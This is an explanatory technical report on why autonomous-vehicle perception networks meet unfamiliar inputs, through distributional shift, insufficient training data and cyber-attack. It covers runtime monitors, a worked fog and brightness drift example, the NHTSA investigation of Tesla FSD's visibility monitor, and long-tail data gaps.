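# Unknown inputs in autonomous vehicle perception: distributional shift, insufficient training data and cyber-attack

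## What counts as an unknown input, and the three causes

In autonomous driving, an unknown input is sensor data unlike the data the vehicle's perception software was trained on. That software consists mostly of neural networks, which are programs with millions of adjustable numbers, or weights, that engineers tune on recorded and labelled driving scenes until the outputs match the labels. Such networks work well on roads, weather and objects that resemble the recordings, but on anything else they may miss a pedestrian or misread a sign, often with no indication of a problem in the output. Unknown inputs arise because the world or the sensors have changed since training, because the training data never covered the case, or because an attacker has supplied or altered the input. Engineers try to catch them on the road with runtime monitors, which run beside a perception network and raise an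 alarm when its input, internal activity or output looks unsafe.

### From sensor data to a driving decision

A camera produces a grid of coloured pixels. Lidar times the reflections of laser pulses to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar does something similar with radio waves, in less detail, but it works better in fog and measures speed directly. *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual way of processing this data. Perception networks label the parts of the scene (road, path, tree, building), estimate how far away things are and locate the vehicle. A prediction component then predicts how other road users will move, and a decision component turns those predictions into motor commands. Designers can also train one network to go straight from sensor data to control.

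Errors in one component of this chain carry through to later ones. McAllister and colleagues cite the first fatal crash of an assisted driving system, in which the perception component mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky and the error reached motion planning. They also describe a hypothetical junction where a network detects an oncoming car but misses its flashing indicator. If the network passes on only its best guess, the prediction component has no basis for predicting that the car will turn.

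Networks give confident outputs for unfamiliar objects partly because of how they calculate probabilities. To classify an object, a network computes a score $z_k$ for each class $k$ it has been given, then usually converts the scores with the softmax function, $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The results are positive and add up to one for every input. Suppose the scores are 8 for pedestrian, 2 for cyclist and 1 for car. Softmax gives 99.7% pedestrian, and the same scores would give the same figure if the picture showed someone on an electric scooter and the network had no class for that. The scooter example comes from Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), who note in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that many detection datasets contain no electric scooters, so a detector would generally class the rider as a pedestrian. They warn against reading softmax values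 as the chance that the network is right, because the formula assumes a complete list of classes.

The other part is training, which adjusts the network to produce correct outputs on the training examples but leaves its outputs on other inputs largely to chance. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) describes the result as extrapolation, in which the network applies its learned patterns to inputs where they no longer hold.

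One proposed remedy is Bayesian. The engineer keeps a probability distribution over all the weight settings $w$ that fit the training data $D$, and averages their predictions:

$$p(y|x) = \int p(y|x,w)\,p(w|D)\,dw$$

Where the settings disagree, the prediction is uncertain, and in 2017 McAllister and colleagues proposed using this uncertainty to measure how familiar a scene is. But McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018) noted in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* that, in practice, such models still make overconfident predictions on unfamiliar data. The distribution over weights comes entirely from $D$. It can cover a city street missing from a city dataset, but it gives no dependable guidance about country roads, and more city data would not change that.

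### A definition that nobody can apply exactly

Statisticians treat the training examples as draws from a probability distribution, the training distribution $p_{\text{train}}$. An input $x$ is out-of-distribution (OOD) if $p_{\text{train}}(x) < \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small threshold that somebody has to choose. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) treats "corner cases" similarly, placing them in the low-density regions of the observed training data.

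The term OOD is also used more loosely. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) classifies an input as OOD if it is sampled from a distribution that differs at all from the training distribution, and acknowledges that the field has no well-defined notion of OOD. By that definition, an image of an ordinary sunny street is OOD if it comes from a city with slightly different traffic. This makes OOD a property of the images' source, whereas the $\varepsilon$ definition applies to each frame, which is more useful to a vehicle that has to act on the current frame.

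The definition is hard to apply because engineers don't have $p_{\text{train}}$, only a finite sample from it. A one-megapixel colour image has three million values, each between 0 and 255, so there are $256^{3{,}000{,}000}$ possible images, a number with more than seven million digits. Almost every new frame has never occurred before, so engineers can't estimate its probability by counting past occurrences. Abrecht and colleagues conclude that nobody can specify a driving domain at the level of pixels, and that engineers must describe it in human terms such as weather and road layout.

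The remaining option is to estimate each frame's density. A generative model, a network that learns to produce images like the training images, can do this. McAllister and colleagues use such a model but admit that the encoding network may itself behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs.

Even an exact value of $p_{\text{train}}(x)$ would measure only how unfamiliar an input is, and an unfamiliar input is not necessarily dangerous. McAllister and colleagues imagine a robot whose collision-avoidance network was trained in buildings with white ceilings. An image with a black ceiling would be improbable under the training distribution, but the network may still steer well. Abrecht and colleagues make a similar point with a road sign that orders drivers to stop but is absent from the training data. If the network mistakes it for a different sign that also means stop, the vehicle still stops.

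### The map of Hodge, Paterson and Habli

Vehicle makers set their own boundary, the operational design domain (ODD), which covers the roads, weather, speeds, times of day and other conditions in which a vehicle is meant to drive itself. The ODD is described in words, but the network receives only pixels and points. The distribution of that data depends on both the ODD and the sensor, so two camera models on the same road produce different data.

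*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) represents the two boundaries as nested regions. The largest region, W, is everything the vehicle could encounter. W contains C, the ODD, and C contains M, the part of the ODD that the trained model covers. Scattered gaps within M, labelled B, are where the model fails although it should have coped. For a level 5 vehicle, which has no limits on where it can drive, C equals W.

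Their illustration is a traffic-sign detector built for Europe:

- A Chinese sign lies outside C. The makers never intended the vehicle to handle it.
- A rare European sign with only a handful of training images lies inside C but outside M. The vehicle ought to recognise it, and the data were too thin.
- A sign that the model failed to learn because of the way its developers tuned the training settings lies in B.

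Hodge and colleagues call both European signs OOD with respect to the model. For the badly learned sign, this conflicts with the $\varepsilon$ definition. If the training set held plenty of images of that sign, its probability under the training distribution is high, and a monitor that compares inputs with the training data has no basis for flagging it. The distinction between the two European signs is also unclear. In one passage Hodge and colleagues attribute the B gaps to the model's structure or its training, and in a later one they add insufficient and erroneous data. An engineer who finds a detector failing on a sign with forty training images may not be able to tell which fault caused the failure without collecting more images and retraining.

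The map also leaves out the case where a vehicle leaves its ODD but still records familiar images. An ODD can exclude places and hours, so a vehicle restricted to one town can cross into the next and record images just like those it recorded a minute before. No check on the images alone would reveal that it had left its ODD.

### Three causes, sorted by when the gap opens

Distributional shift occurs when the world, the sensors or the place of use changes after training, so that data that once represented the road well no longer do. When training data are insufficient, the gap in the data exists from the start, because the people who collected them missed a case in the vehicle's normal domain or recorded too little of it. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats some incompleteness of this kind as unavoidable. In a cyber-attack, the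 attacker creates a gap or exploits an existing one, and chooses when to do so. Safety researchers often name some of these causes together. The University of York, for example, lists both distributional shift and incomplete training scenarios as reasons why an autonomous vehicle's learned behaviour may go wrong.

The causes overlap, so a single image of a snow-covered street can be classified in more than one way. In *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Madala and Do described a vehicle whose makers never trained it for snow because snow seldom fell in its region, which sounds like insufficient training data. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) classifies severe weather as "natural distribution shift", its term for scenes that are rare in training, whatever the reason. The image fits in at least two places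 in Abrecht and colleagues' classification. They give the change from summer to winter as an example of shift over time, and they put weather that is missing or under-represented in the data under "domain mismatch".

Statistical definitions of shift don't separate distributional shift from insufficient training data, because they don't specify when the difference arose. Covariate shift, the most common formal notion, means that the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ differs between training and use while the correct label for a given input, $p(y|x)$, stays the same. This covers both a climate that has become snowier since training and a dataset that lacks snow because nobody collected data in January. Hodge and colleagues list biased sampling as a cause of covariate shift, along with faulty sensors and heavier fog than the designers expected. They also list it under shifts in the labels, for classes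 that were too rare or too dangerous to record.

The remedy depends on when the input first appeared. A longer collection campaign could have included January in the dataset, but it could not have recorded electric scooters before anyone rode them. For inputs like scooters, the maker has to notice the change and update the network.

Attacks need separate treatment because an attacker can make a one-in-a-billion input occur every day at the same junction, so engineers can't tolerate a failure just because the input that causes it is naturally rare. Some attack inputs are also close to familiar ones, since an attacker may change an ordinary image only slightly or feed a sensor a false signal that looks routine. Abrecht and colleagues would not count the attacker as the source of the trouble. In their example, a patch hides a stop sign from a detector, and they treat the network's brittleness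 as the source and the patch as the trigger.

### Other ways of drawing the lines

Other lists differ partly because they classify different things. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) categorises test images. Schotschneider and colleagues classify the ways a network can fail. *Potential Sources of Sensor Data Anomalies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a taxonomy from Chang'an University and University College Dublin, classifies the sources of strange sensor readings.

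| List | Categories | Where missing training data goes |
|---|---|---|
| Ferreira and colleagues | Novel classes; adversarial inputs; distributional shifts; noise; anomalies such as an all-black image | Behind OOD data in general |
| Schotschneider and colleagues | Generalization errors; OOD errors; adversarial attacks | Generalization errors |
| Zhao and colleagues | Faults of vehicle components; failure to adapt to the environment; cyber-attacks; faults or design deficiencies of sensors | No category of its own |

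All three sources treat attacks as a separate category. They classify missing data differently, which affects what one can expect of a monitor. Schotschneider and colleagues define generalization errors as mistakes on inputs from the same distribution as the training data, and name lack of diversity in that data as one cause. But their examples of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs include unusual poses and viewpoints. A pedestrian bent over a dropped bag, in a pose missing from the training data, could therefore fit either category. If a failure to recognize her is classed as a generalization error, an OOD detector would not be expected to flag her.

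Ferreira and colleagues introduce OOD data as familiar classes with altered characteristics, but then list novel classes first among the five types. Their example of a novel class is a dog classifier faced with an unfamiliar kind of dog, which many people would call a familiar class with altered characteristics.

The taxonomy of Zhao and colleagues does not specifically address training data, but it contains the most useful warning of the three. They write the diagnosis as a mapping $s = f(a)$ from an anomaly $a$ in the data to its source $s$, and point out that one anomaly can usually have several sources, so the data alone are often not enough to identify the source. A blurred camera image might mean fog, a failing lens or tampering. A monitor would be correct to flag the image in each case, but its alarm would not identify the cause.

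### Unknown to whom

So far "unknown" has meant unknown to a network. Madala and Do argue that safety engineers should ask separately whether an input is unknown to the machine-learning model, to the vehicle as a whole and to the people who built it.

A simple example of an unknown input is a kind of pedestrian missing from the model's training data, such as people in a certain type of clothing. Madala and Do distinguish this from a pedestrian whom the model detects in one frame and misses in the next. They call the second case an "unknown known" because the model has learned the category but fails to apply it.

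The vehicle may still be safe when one of its models fails, because another model or sensor can detect the object it missed. But the software may ignore the correct detection. In one example, the camera network misses a pedestrian and the lidar detects her, but the software ignores the lidar because its designers gave the camera priority. In another example, intended for engineers, the vehicle hits a pedestrian in a reflective costume because nobody on the design team had considered that possibility.

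These lists of unknowns need not match. A network may generalise correctly to an object that its engineers never considered. Engineers may also know that people differ in appearance but assume, without checking, that the detector works on all of them.

Industry practice mostly takes the engineers' side of this. ISO 21448 is the international standard on hazards that arise when a vehicle has no broken part but its functions fall short of the situation, and it sorts driving scenarios into four areas:

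| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 2 | Area 1 |
| Unknown | Area 3 | Area 4 |

The aim is to enlarge Area 1 and shrink Areas 2 and 3. The reflective costume starts in Area 3, moves to Area 2 after the collision and an investigation, and moves to Area 1 if engineers find a fix that works. Analysis alone cannot empty Area 3, so the standard calls for makers to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable and to keep watching for new risks once the vehicles are in use. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) applies the process to perception and identifies driving in surroundings too different from the training data as a major hazard. For camera data, it argues, the process should result in a formal safety requirement for an onboard monitor that can reject such inputs.

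## How distributional shift produces unfamiliar inputs

A perception network is trained on data from particular roads, sensors and months, and its weights stay fixed when any of these change. Abrecht and colleagues point out that deep learning relies on a stationary distribution, one that stays the same from training to use, and that a vehicle's inputs naturally move away from it over the vehicle's years in service.

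### Which probability changes

Write $x$ for an input and $y$ for its correct label. The probability of meeting the two together splits in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y|x) = p(y)\,p(x|y)$$

The split $p(x)\,p(y|x)$ describes how often an image occurs and what the right label for it is. The split $p(y)\,p(x|y)$ describes how often an object, such as a pedestrian, occurs and what it looks like. Hodge and colleagues define three kinds of shift by which term changes and which stays fixed.

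| Shift | Changes | Stays fixed | Driving example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $p(x)$ | $p(y\mid x)$ | A network trained on daytime images works at night |
| Label shift | $p(y)$ | $p(x\mid y)$ | A vehicle moves to a city with far more cyclists |
| Concept shift | $p(y\mid x)$ | $p(x)$ | A vehicle trained where traffic keeps right moves to a country where it keeps left |

In the night example, brightness and contrast change, but a picture of a pedestrian is still a picture of a pedestrian.

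Label shift can make a network wrong even though every object looks just as it did in training. Suppose, as an invented example, that a certain dim silhouette appears in 2% of images of cyclists and 1% of images of pedestrians. In the training city, one in ten of these road users is a cyclist, so by Bayes' rule the chance that the silhouette is a cyclist is $0.1 \times 0.02$ divided by $0.1 \times 0.02 + 0.9 \times 0.01$, or 18%. In a city where half of them are cyclists, the chance is 67%. Cyclist is now the more likely class, but the network still outputs 18%. Engineers who know the new proportions can correct this without retraining by multiplying each class's probability by its new share over its old share, then rescaling the results to add up to one.

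That repair fails for a novel class, meaning a kind of object for which the network has no category. The class's old share was zero, and the network has no output for that class to multiply. Hodge and colleagues nevertheless use a new class appearing among the old ones to illustrate label shift.

A photograph of an empty country road without markings can illustrate concept shift. In France the right half of the road is the vehicle's own lane, and in Britain it is the lane for oncoming traffic. A network trained in France to mark the vehicle's own lane would mark the wrong one in Britain. The image might closely resemble the training images, so a check for unusual images would not detect the error.

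Papers differ in how they name types of shift. When a pedestrian detector trained in summer meets people in heavy winter coats, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, class the change as "semantic shift", a term Hodge and colleagues use for label and concept shift. By the formulas it is covariate shift, since the correct label for any given picture has not changed. Ferreira and colleagues accept that it could be seen that way, but they keep it separate because removing noise or switching to a backup camera won't help when nothing is wrong with the picture.

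### What changes in the pixels and the lidar points

The first layers of an image network compute weighted sums over small patches of pixels, and many of these sums respond to edges, where brightness changes sharply. Later layers combine edges into larger features such as wheels, limbs and the outlines of signs. Lidar networks similarly rely on the density of points and the shapes they form. A physical change impairs perception when it weakens these features, moves them or adds false ones.

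Fog weakens the edges in a camera image by mixing light from the scene with light that the droplets scatter into the camera. A standard model of a foggy pixel is $I = tJ + (1-t)A$, where $J$ is the brightness in clear air, $A$ is the brightness of the fog and $t$ is the fraction of light that gets through, which falls exponentially with distance. In an invented example, a dark car has brightness 40, the road behind it 90 and the fog 200. If a fifth of the light gets through, the car appears at 168 and the road at 178. The difference between them shrinks from 50 to 10, so a filter that responds to edges gives a fifth of its usual response. Nearby objects keep most of their contrast, so distant cars disappear first.

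In fog, a lidar pulse weakens on its way to an object and again on its way back. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* (Iqbal, Massoud and Noureldin, 2026) gives the returning power as $P \propto e^{-2\zeta R}$, where $R$ is the distance to the object and $\zeta$ measures how strongly the air weakens the beam. If $\zeta$ were 0.01 per metre, a value chosen for illustration, 67% of the power would survive the round trip to an object 20 metres away and 14% would survive at 100 metres, before accounting for the ordinary weakening with distance. Echoes too weak for the receiver to detect are missing from the point cloud. The droplets also return echoes, which appear as points in empty air near the vehicle. A network that learned to recognise cars as dense clusters therefore receives only a few scattered points from a car, along with false points from the fog. Radar is less affected,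 although Iqbal and colleagues note that intense rain fills its short range with false echoes.

At night a camera collects fewer photons, so random noise makes up more of each pixel value and creates small false edges. Headlights may light a pedestrian's legs but leave her head and shoulders dark, which removes half the outline a detector looks for. Low sun can push pixels to their maximum value, 255 in an ordinary image, so that everything within the glare becomes the same white. Carmakers buy cameras with a wide dynamic range to reduce this effect. Iqbal and colleagues give the requirement as 120 decibels or more, a ratio of about a million to one between the brightest and darkest light the camera can record in one scene.

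More training data helps with only some of these problems. A network can learn from foggy images to respond to fainter edges, but it cannot learn to find a car in a patch of saturated pixels, because those pixels contain no information about the car. A vehicle can therefore fail in glare even if its training data included many examples of glare.

Unlike weather, dirt on a lens stays in one place in the frame. A splash of mud blurs the same patch of every image, so a pedestrian's outline blurs as she walks behind that patch and sharpens again on the other side. On a lidar's window, water droplets, ice and mud create false points close to the sensor. Ferreira and colleagues list shifted pixels and random noise among the effects of electronic defects. Hodge and colleagues add worn mountings, which let a sensor vibrate, and a software fault in which one module assumes Celsius while the rest of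 the system assumes Fahrenheit.

A change in a camera's mounting can make a network misjudge distance even when every image is sharp. One cue to distance is how far below the horizon an object touches the road. For a camera at height $h$ with focal length $f$ in pixels, a point on flat road at distance $d$ appears $hf/d$ pixels below the horizon. If a hypothetical camera is 1.5 metres up and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 50 metres ahead touches the road 30 pixels below the horizon. If the bracket then sags so that the camera points one degree further down, the whole scene moves up the image by about 17 pixels. The car's tyres now appear only 13 pixels below the row where the horizon used to be, which in the training data meant a car about 120 metres away. A network that relied on this cue alone would estimate more than twice the actual room to brake. The car's apparent size would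 contradict the cue, but it is hard to know how much weight a given network puts on each.

The type of shift depends on the task as well as on the physical change. Hodge and colleagues list a changed camera angle among the shifts in labels. If a sagging bracket changes the angle, this causes concept shift for a network that estimates distance, because the same image now has a different correct answer. For a network that only names objects, the correct label stays the same, so the change causes covariate shift.

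Misalignment also breaks the match between sensors, although each sensor's data would look normal on its own. Iqbal and colleagues calculate that a rotation of one degree between camera and lidar moves a point sideways by 1.75 metres at a range of 100 metres. A timing error of 10 milliseconds at 30 metres per second adds 0.3 metres along the road. They describe how such an error can grow when the software pairs a pedestrian in the image with lidar points that belong to something else. The tracker then assigns too much certainty to the pedestrian's position, and the planner accepts a gap in traffic that it should have rejected.

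Moving a vehicle to a new city or country changes what its sensors detect, even though the sensors stay the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car designed for American roads and imported to the United Kingdom, where the vehicles, weather and road layout all differ from what its designers expected. Signs have different shapes and colours in camera images. Narrower streets bring walls and parked cars closer, which changes the density of points throughout the lidar cloud. Iqbal and colleagues add that rural roads, with their unclear edges and unfamiliar obstacles, are difficult for networks trained mostly in cities.

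The context in which objects appear can also change, and networks use context to recognise objects. Abrecht and colleagues cite an experiment in which pasting a guitar over a picture of a monkey led a network to detect a person, presumably because guitars in its training images usually appeared with people. A driving network could similarly learn to associate pedestrians with raised pavements, and perform worse in a village without raised pavements.

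New vehicle designs can alter sensor data in ways a human driver would never notice. LED traffic lights and brake lights flash on and off faster than the eye can follow. A camera with a short exposure may catch the lamp while it is off, so a lit signal appears dark in the frame. Iqbal and colleagues warn that a network can systematically miss such signals without the problem appearing in benchmarks recorded under normal conditions. Large, smooth body panels can also reflect lidar pulses away from the sensor, leaving holes in the data where a solid vehicle should be.

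A person riding an electric scooter has the outline of someone standing but moves much faster than a pedestrian. If the detector classifies the rider as a pedestrian, the prediction component may forecast a walking pace.

Road layouts change most often at roadworks. Temporary lines cross the permanent ones, and the scars of removed markings can still look like paint in low sun. A lane detector then finds strong edges for two incompatible lanes. Worn markings cause the opposite problem, because the lane has not moved but its edges have faded.

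### Sudden shifts and slow drift

Some changes happen suddenly, from one frame to the next. Hodge and colleagues describe a car that takes a tunnel under a river because the bridge on its planned route has closed. A software update that changes how the vehicle scales pixel values alters every image from the moment it is installed. Other changes are gradual, such as the seasons altering the view over months or sensors aging over years. Fashion and technology change at no fixed pace.

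A sudden shift gives a clear before and after, but in slow drift today's frames look much like yesterday's, and most of them also look like something in the training data. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that the average brightness of a training frame, on a scale from 0 to 255, follows a bell curve with mean 120 and standard deviation 20. The 1st percentile is then about 73, which is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. An engineer flags any darker frame as unusual, which includes 1% of ordinary frames. As evening approaches, the mean falls and the spread stays the same.

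| Conditions | Mean brightness | Frames below the 1st percentile of training |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 120 | 1% |
| Late afternoon | 110 | 3% |
| Dusk | 100 | 9% |
| Late dusk | 80 | 37% |
| Night | 60 | 75% |

By dusk the distribution has shifted by one standard deviation, yet 91% of frames still pass. Even at night, a quarter pass. Raising the cut-off to 100 would catch half the dusk frames but would also flag 16% of ordinary ones. Because the ordinary and dusk distributions overlap, no cut-off on single frames can separate them completely.

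An average over many frames reveals a shift much more clearly than a single frame does. The mean brightness of 25 unrelated frames has a standard deviation of only $20/\sqrt{25} = 4$, so an average of 100 at dusk lies five standard deviations below the training mean. This calculation requires the frames to be unrelated. A camera may record thirty frames a second, so 25 consecutive frames show almost the same scene and together give little more evidence than one. Collecting frames from 25 different scenes could take minutes, which is fast enough to detect a lens that is slowly getting dirty but far too slow to detect that the car has entered a tunnel.

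### How much performance falls

Brightness is also the easiest shift to test. In *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, Sikar and Garcez (2024) used frames from a driving simulator, each with the steering angle that a conventional controller had chosen. They added the same amount to every pixel, from −120 to +120, cut off the results at 0 and 255, and used a trained network to predict a steering angle each time, for a total of more than ten million predictions. The network could barely follow the correct steering at +80, and at +120 it had clearly stopped steering. They put the limit of safe operation somewhere between +40 and +80, and found roughly the same limit for darkening.

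On that evidence, the hypothetical dusk above, with frames 20 levels darker than in training, would be hard to notice and would do little harm to this network's performance. Real dusk is harder to handle because it brings noise, shadows and headlights, which a uniform subtraction leaves out. The test was also easier than real driving because the frames came from a recording, so a wrong steering angle never carried the car towards the edge of the road, where the next view would have been even less familiar.

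Sikar and Garcez then tried to express the shift as a distance between images. They compared the histograms of pixel values in two frames, where an overlap of 1 means the histograms are identical. For one random pair of frames from the same simulated road, the overlap was 0.83 before any shift, 0.63 when they brightened one frame by 40 levels and 0.28 at 80 levels. For another pair, it fell from 0.80 to 0.37 at 40 levels. The same change in brightness therefore produced very different distances depending on the scene, which makes it hard to set a single safe limit.

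The most severe weather effect that Iqbal and colleagues report is for lidar, whose probability of detecting distant objects fell well below 50% in controlled experiments with heavy rain and dense fog. Because the loss grows exponentially with range, this figure applies only to the distances tested, and the same lidar may still detect nearby objects well. For cameras, Abrecht and colleagues cite experiments in which a mismatch in weather alone heavily affected a network that estimates depth from images.

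Headline benchmark scores leave out most of the effect of distributional shift. In 2024 Ferreira and colleagues reported a best result of 84.5% on Cityscapes, a dataset of European street scenes, where the score measures how well the predicted regions of an image overlap the true ones. The best object detector on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, scored around 63% on a measure that combines missed objects with false detections. In both cases researchers treat the test images as coming from the same distribution as the training images. Cityscapes partly tests a change of city, because its makers assigned each city entirely to one part of the dataset, so near-identical pictures of one street can't appear in both training and testing. A high score on Cityscapes shows that a network can handle new streets in similar cities, but it is little evidence of how the network will perform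 in snow or at midnight.

How much a vehicle's perception degrades depends on its sensors, since a condition that impairs one may not affect another. A vehicle with only cameras cannot fall back on lidar when its cameras are impaired. Iqbal and colleagues describe Mixture of Multi-Modal Experts, a design that runs a camera-only decoder, a lidar-only decoder and a combined decoder in parallel and sends each object to whichever has the best data at that moment. On nuScenes-R, a driving benchmark with simulated sensor failures, it performed more consistently than networks that always merge the sensor data.

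### The US investigation of Tesla's camera system

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver assistance system that uses only cameras to perceive the road and requires the driver's supervision. In mid-2021, when Tesla began to drop radar from its cars, it introduced a "degradation detection system", in effect a runtime monitor meant to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver.

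The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether that system works. It opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four reported crashes, and on 18 March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. The agency must conduct an engineering analysis before it can pursue a recall (Chakraborty, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, 2026).

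NHTSA's summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's submissions revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each, FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency has so far established findings only about these particular crashes.

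The broader alleged defect is that FSD's monitor, "both as originally deployed and later updated", fails to detect poor visibility or to warn the driver properly. NHTSA writes that the available data "raise concerns" about this, but it has not found that millions of cars are defective. The agency also suspects there are more crashes than it knows of, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for them. It plans to examine six more recent incidents that may be related.

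Tesla reported the November 2023 fatal crash on 27 June 2024 and began work on an updated monitor the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, so the other six would probably have happened anyway. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

According to NHTSA, Tesla also made a stronger public claim on an earnings call in April 2025, saying that a breakthrough in "direct photon-counting" eliminates the performance loss caused by glare. Working from raw sensor values could recover detail that image processing had discarded, but not detail from a pixel that had already received more light than it could measure. NHTSA has not endorsed the claim. In a letter to Tesla of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asks for a technical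 description, the test results and a list of the hardware that can run the feature.

The letter limits the inquiry to conditions that the vehicle cannot clear for itself, so the inquiry may not cover ordinary rain and darkness, which wipers and headlights can deal with. The letter describes glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common in everyday driving. It is therefore doubtful that these crashes are cases of distributional shift in the strict sense, since Tesla's training data may well contain a great deal of glare. The network may have received an unfamiliar image, or a familiar kind of image in which the car ahead was washed out, and NHTSA has not published evidence that would settle which.

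The agency asks Tesla how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sunlight, and how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view after the obstruction appears. It also asks Tesla to list any conditions of poor visibility that the system cannot recognise. The investigation still appeared to be open in early December 2026, with no recall announced.

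## How insufficient training data leaves cases unknown

A perception network can fail on a road that has not changed since developers recorded it for training, because the recordings are only a sample of what happens there. If a cyclist falls in front of a car on a certain street about once in ten years, a company that records the street for one year will probably not record a fall.

### Why ordinary driving leaves so much out

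A few types of road event, such as a car braking ahead or a pedestrian waiting at a crossing, make up most of driving. The rest form a long tail of many types, each of them rare. How much the tail matters depends on how fast the frequencies fall. Suppose each type were half as common as the one before it. The 20 most common types would then leave out only one event in a million. If the frequencies instead fell with the square of the rank, so that the tenth type was a hundredth as common as the first, the top 20 would leave out 3% of events, and even the top 1,000 would leave out about one in 1,600. Abrecht and colleagues call a tail heavy when its probabilities fall more slowly than exponentially, and warn that engineers can't neglect such a tail.

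Finding these events takes a great deal of driving. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robotaxi company Waymo searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for rare and difficult situations. Automatic rules picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that, leaving roughly 2,000 miles, or 0.03% of the total.

The events that matter most for safety are also the hardest to record on purpose. A company can't endanger children to collect images of them running in front of cars, and images from a crash staged with a dummy don't show a real child. Good test drivers also slow down early, so their recordings contain few examples of the last seconds before a collision.

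The classes a detector learns may leave out objects that the cameras recorded. Annotators labeled strollers and debris in *nuScenes*, a widely used public driving dataset, but *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022) points out that the dataset's benchmark scores detectors only on common classes such as cars and barriers. A detector that follows the benchmark's class list has no category for strollers, even though they appear in its training images.

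Restoring the category does not ensure that detectors learn to recognize it. Detectors retrained on all the annotated classes had an average precision of 0.1 for both children and strollers, on a scale where 100 means that a detector finds every object without false detections. One reason is that standard training gives every example the same weight. If strollers make up one example in 10,000, a network can ignore them with almost no effect on its training score. Engineers can repeat the rare examples or weight them more heavily, but Abrecht and colleagues caution that this may harm performance on other cases.

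Adding a second sensor helped more. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Fusion* (2023) combined detections from a lidar network and a camera network. This method scored 45.4 for strollers, compared with 0.9 for an earlier camera-and-lidar design, but still only 32.1 for children.

### Four kinds of gap

A stroller belongs to a novel class for a detector with no stroller category. Other gaps in the training data occur within or between classes the detector was trained on, so counting the examples in each class will not reveal them.

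Objects in a known class can have attributes that are rare in the training data. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman recalls an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. The dataset may have contained plenty of pedestrians, but few in yellow raincoats or high-visibility vests. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022) uses the detector's features to estimate how densely the training objects cluster around each new object. Engineers then label the objects in the sparsest regions, such as vehicles with irregular shapes. The method improved performance on rare objects by 30.97%.

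Familiar objects can also appear in rare combinations. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, compares two scenes that each contain a person, a pole and a stop sign. In one, a pedestrian rests a hand on a fixed signpost, and the vehicle should stop, let her cross, then drive on. In the other, a construction worker holds the pole, and the vehicle should wait until the worker turns the sign from "stop" to "slow". The network may recognise every object in both scenes and still have no basis for telling the scenes apart. No dataset can cover all combinations, since even thirty yes-or-no features can combine in about a billion ways.

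The fourth kind of gap lies between two well-covered clusters. In Koopman's example, the training data contain dry roads and wet roads but no damp ones, as found after rain once the puddles have gone. A network may arbitrarily treat a damp road as fully dry or fully wet. The gap is sometimes harmless, because a network that outputs a safe speed might output a sensible value between those for dry and wet roads. It cannot interpolate this way for a frozen road, which lies far outside both clusters.

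None of these gaps explains an error on an input that the training data cover well. Hodge and colleagues keep such errors separate on their map of regions, but Koopman defines any mistake by a vehicle without faulty equipment as a result of under-training. Under his definition, companies cannot dismiss failures as rare bad luck, but the remedy for every failure is more data. If retraining with more examples of the failing case does not change the error rate, the cause is more likely to be the network's design, wrong labels or a sensor that never captured the necessary detail.

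### Epistemic uncertainty and why an ensemble can miss it

Epistemic uncertainty is the part of a network's uncertainty that more training data would reduce. The rest is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the input itself. For example, a distant grey smudge six pixels high might be a person or a post, and more training images would not settle which. Abrecht and colleagues note that a single network can learn to estimate its aleatoric uncertainty, but estimating epistemic uncertainty requires an additional source of information.

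Engineers can use an ensemble to look for gaps in the training data. They train several networks on the same task, each from different random starting weights, and compare their outputs for the same image. Plentiful training examples push the networks towards the same answer. Where examples are missing, each network's answer depends on its starting weights, so the networks tend to disagree.

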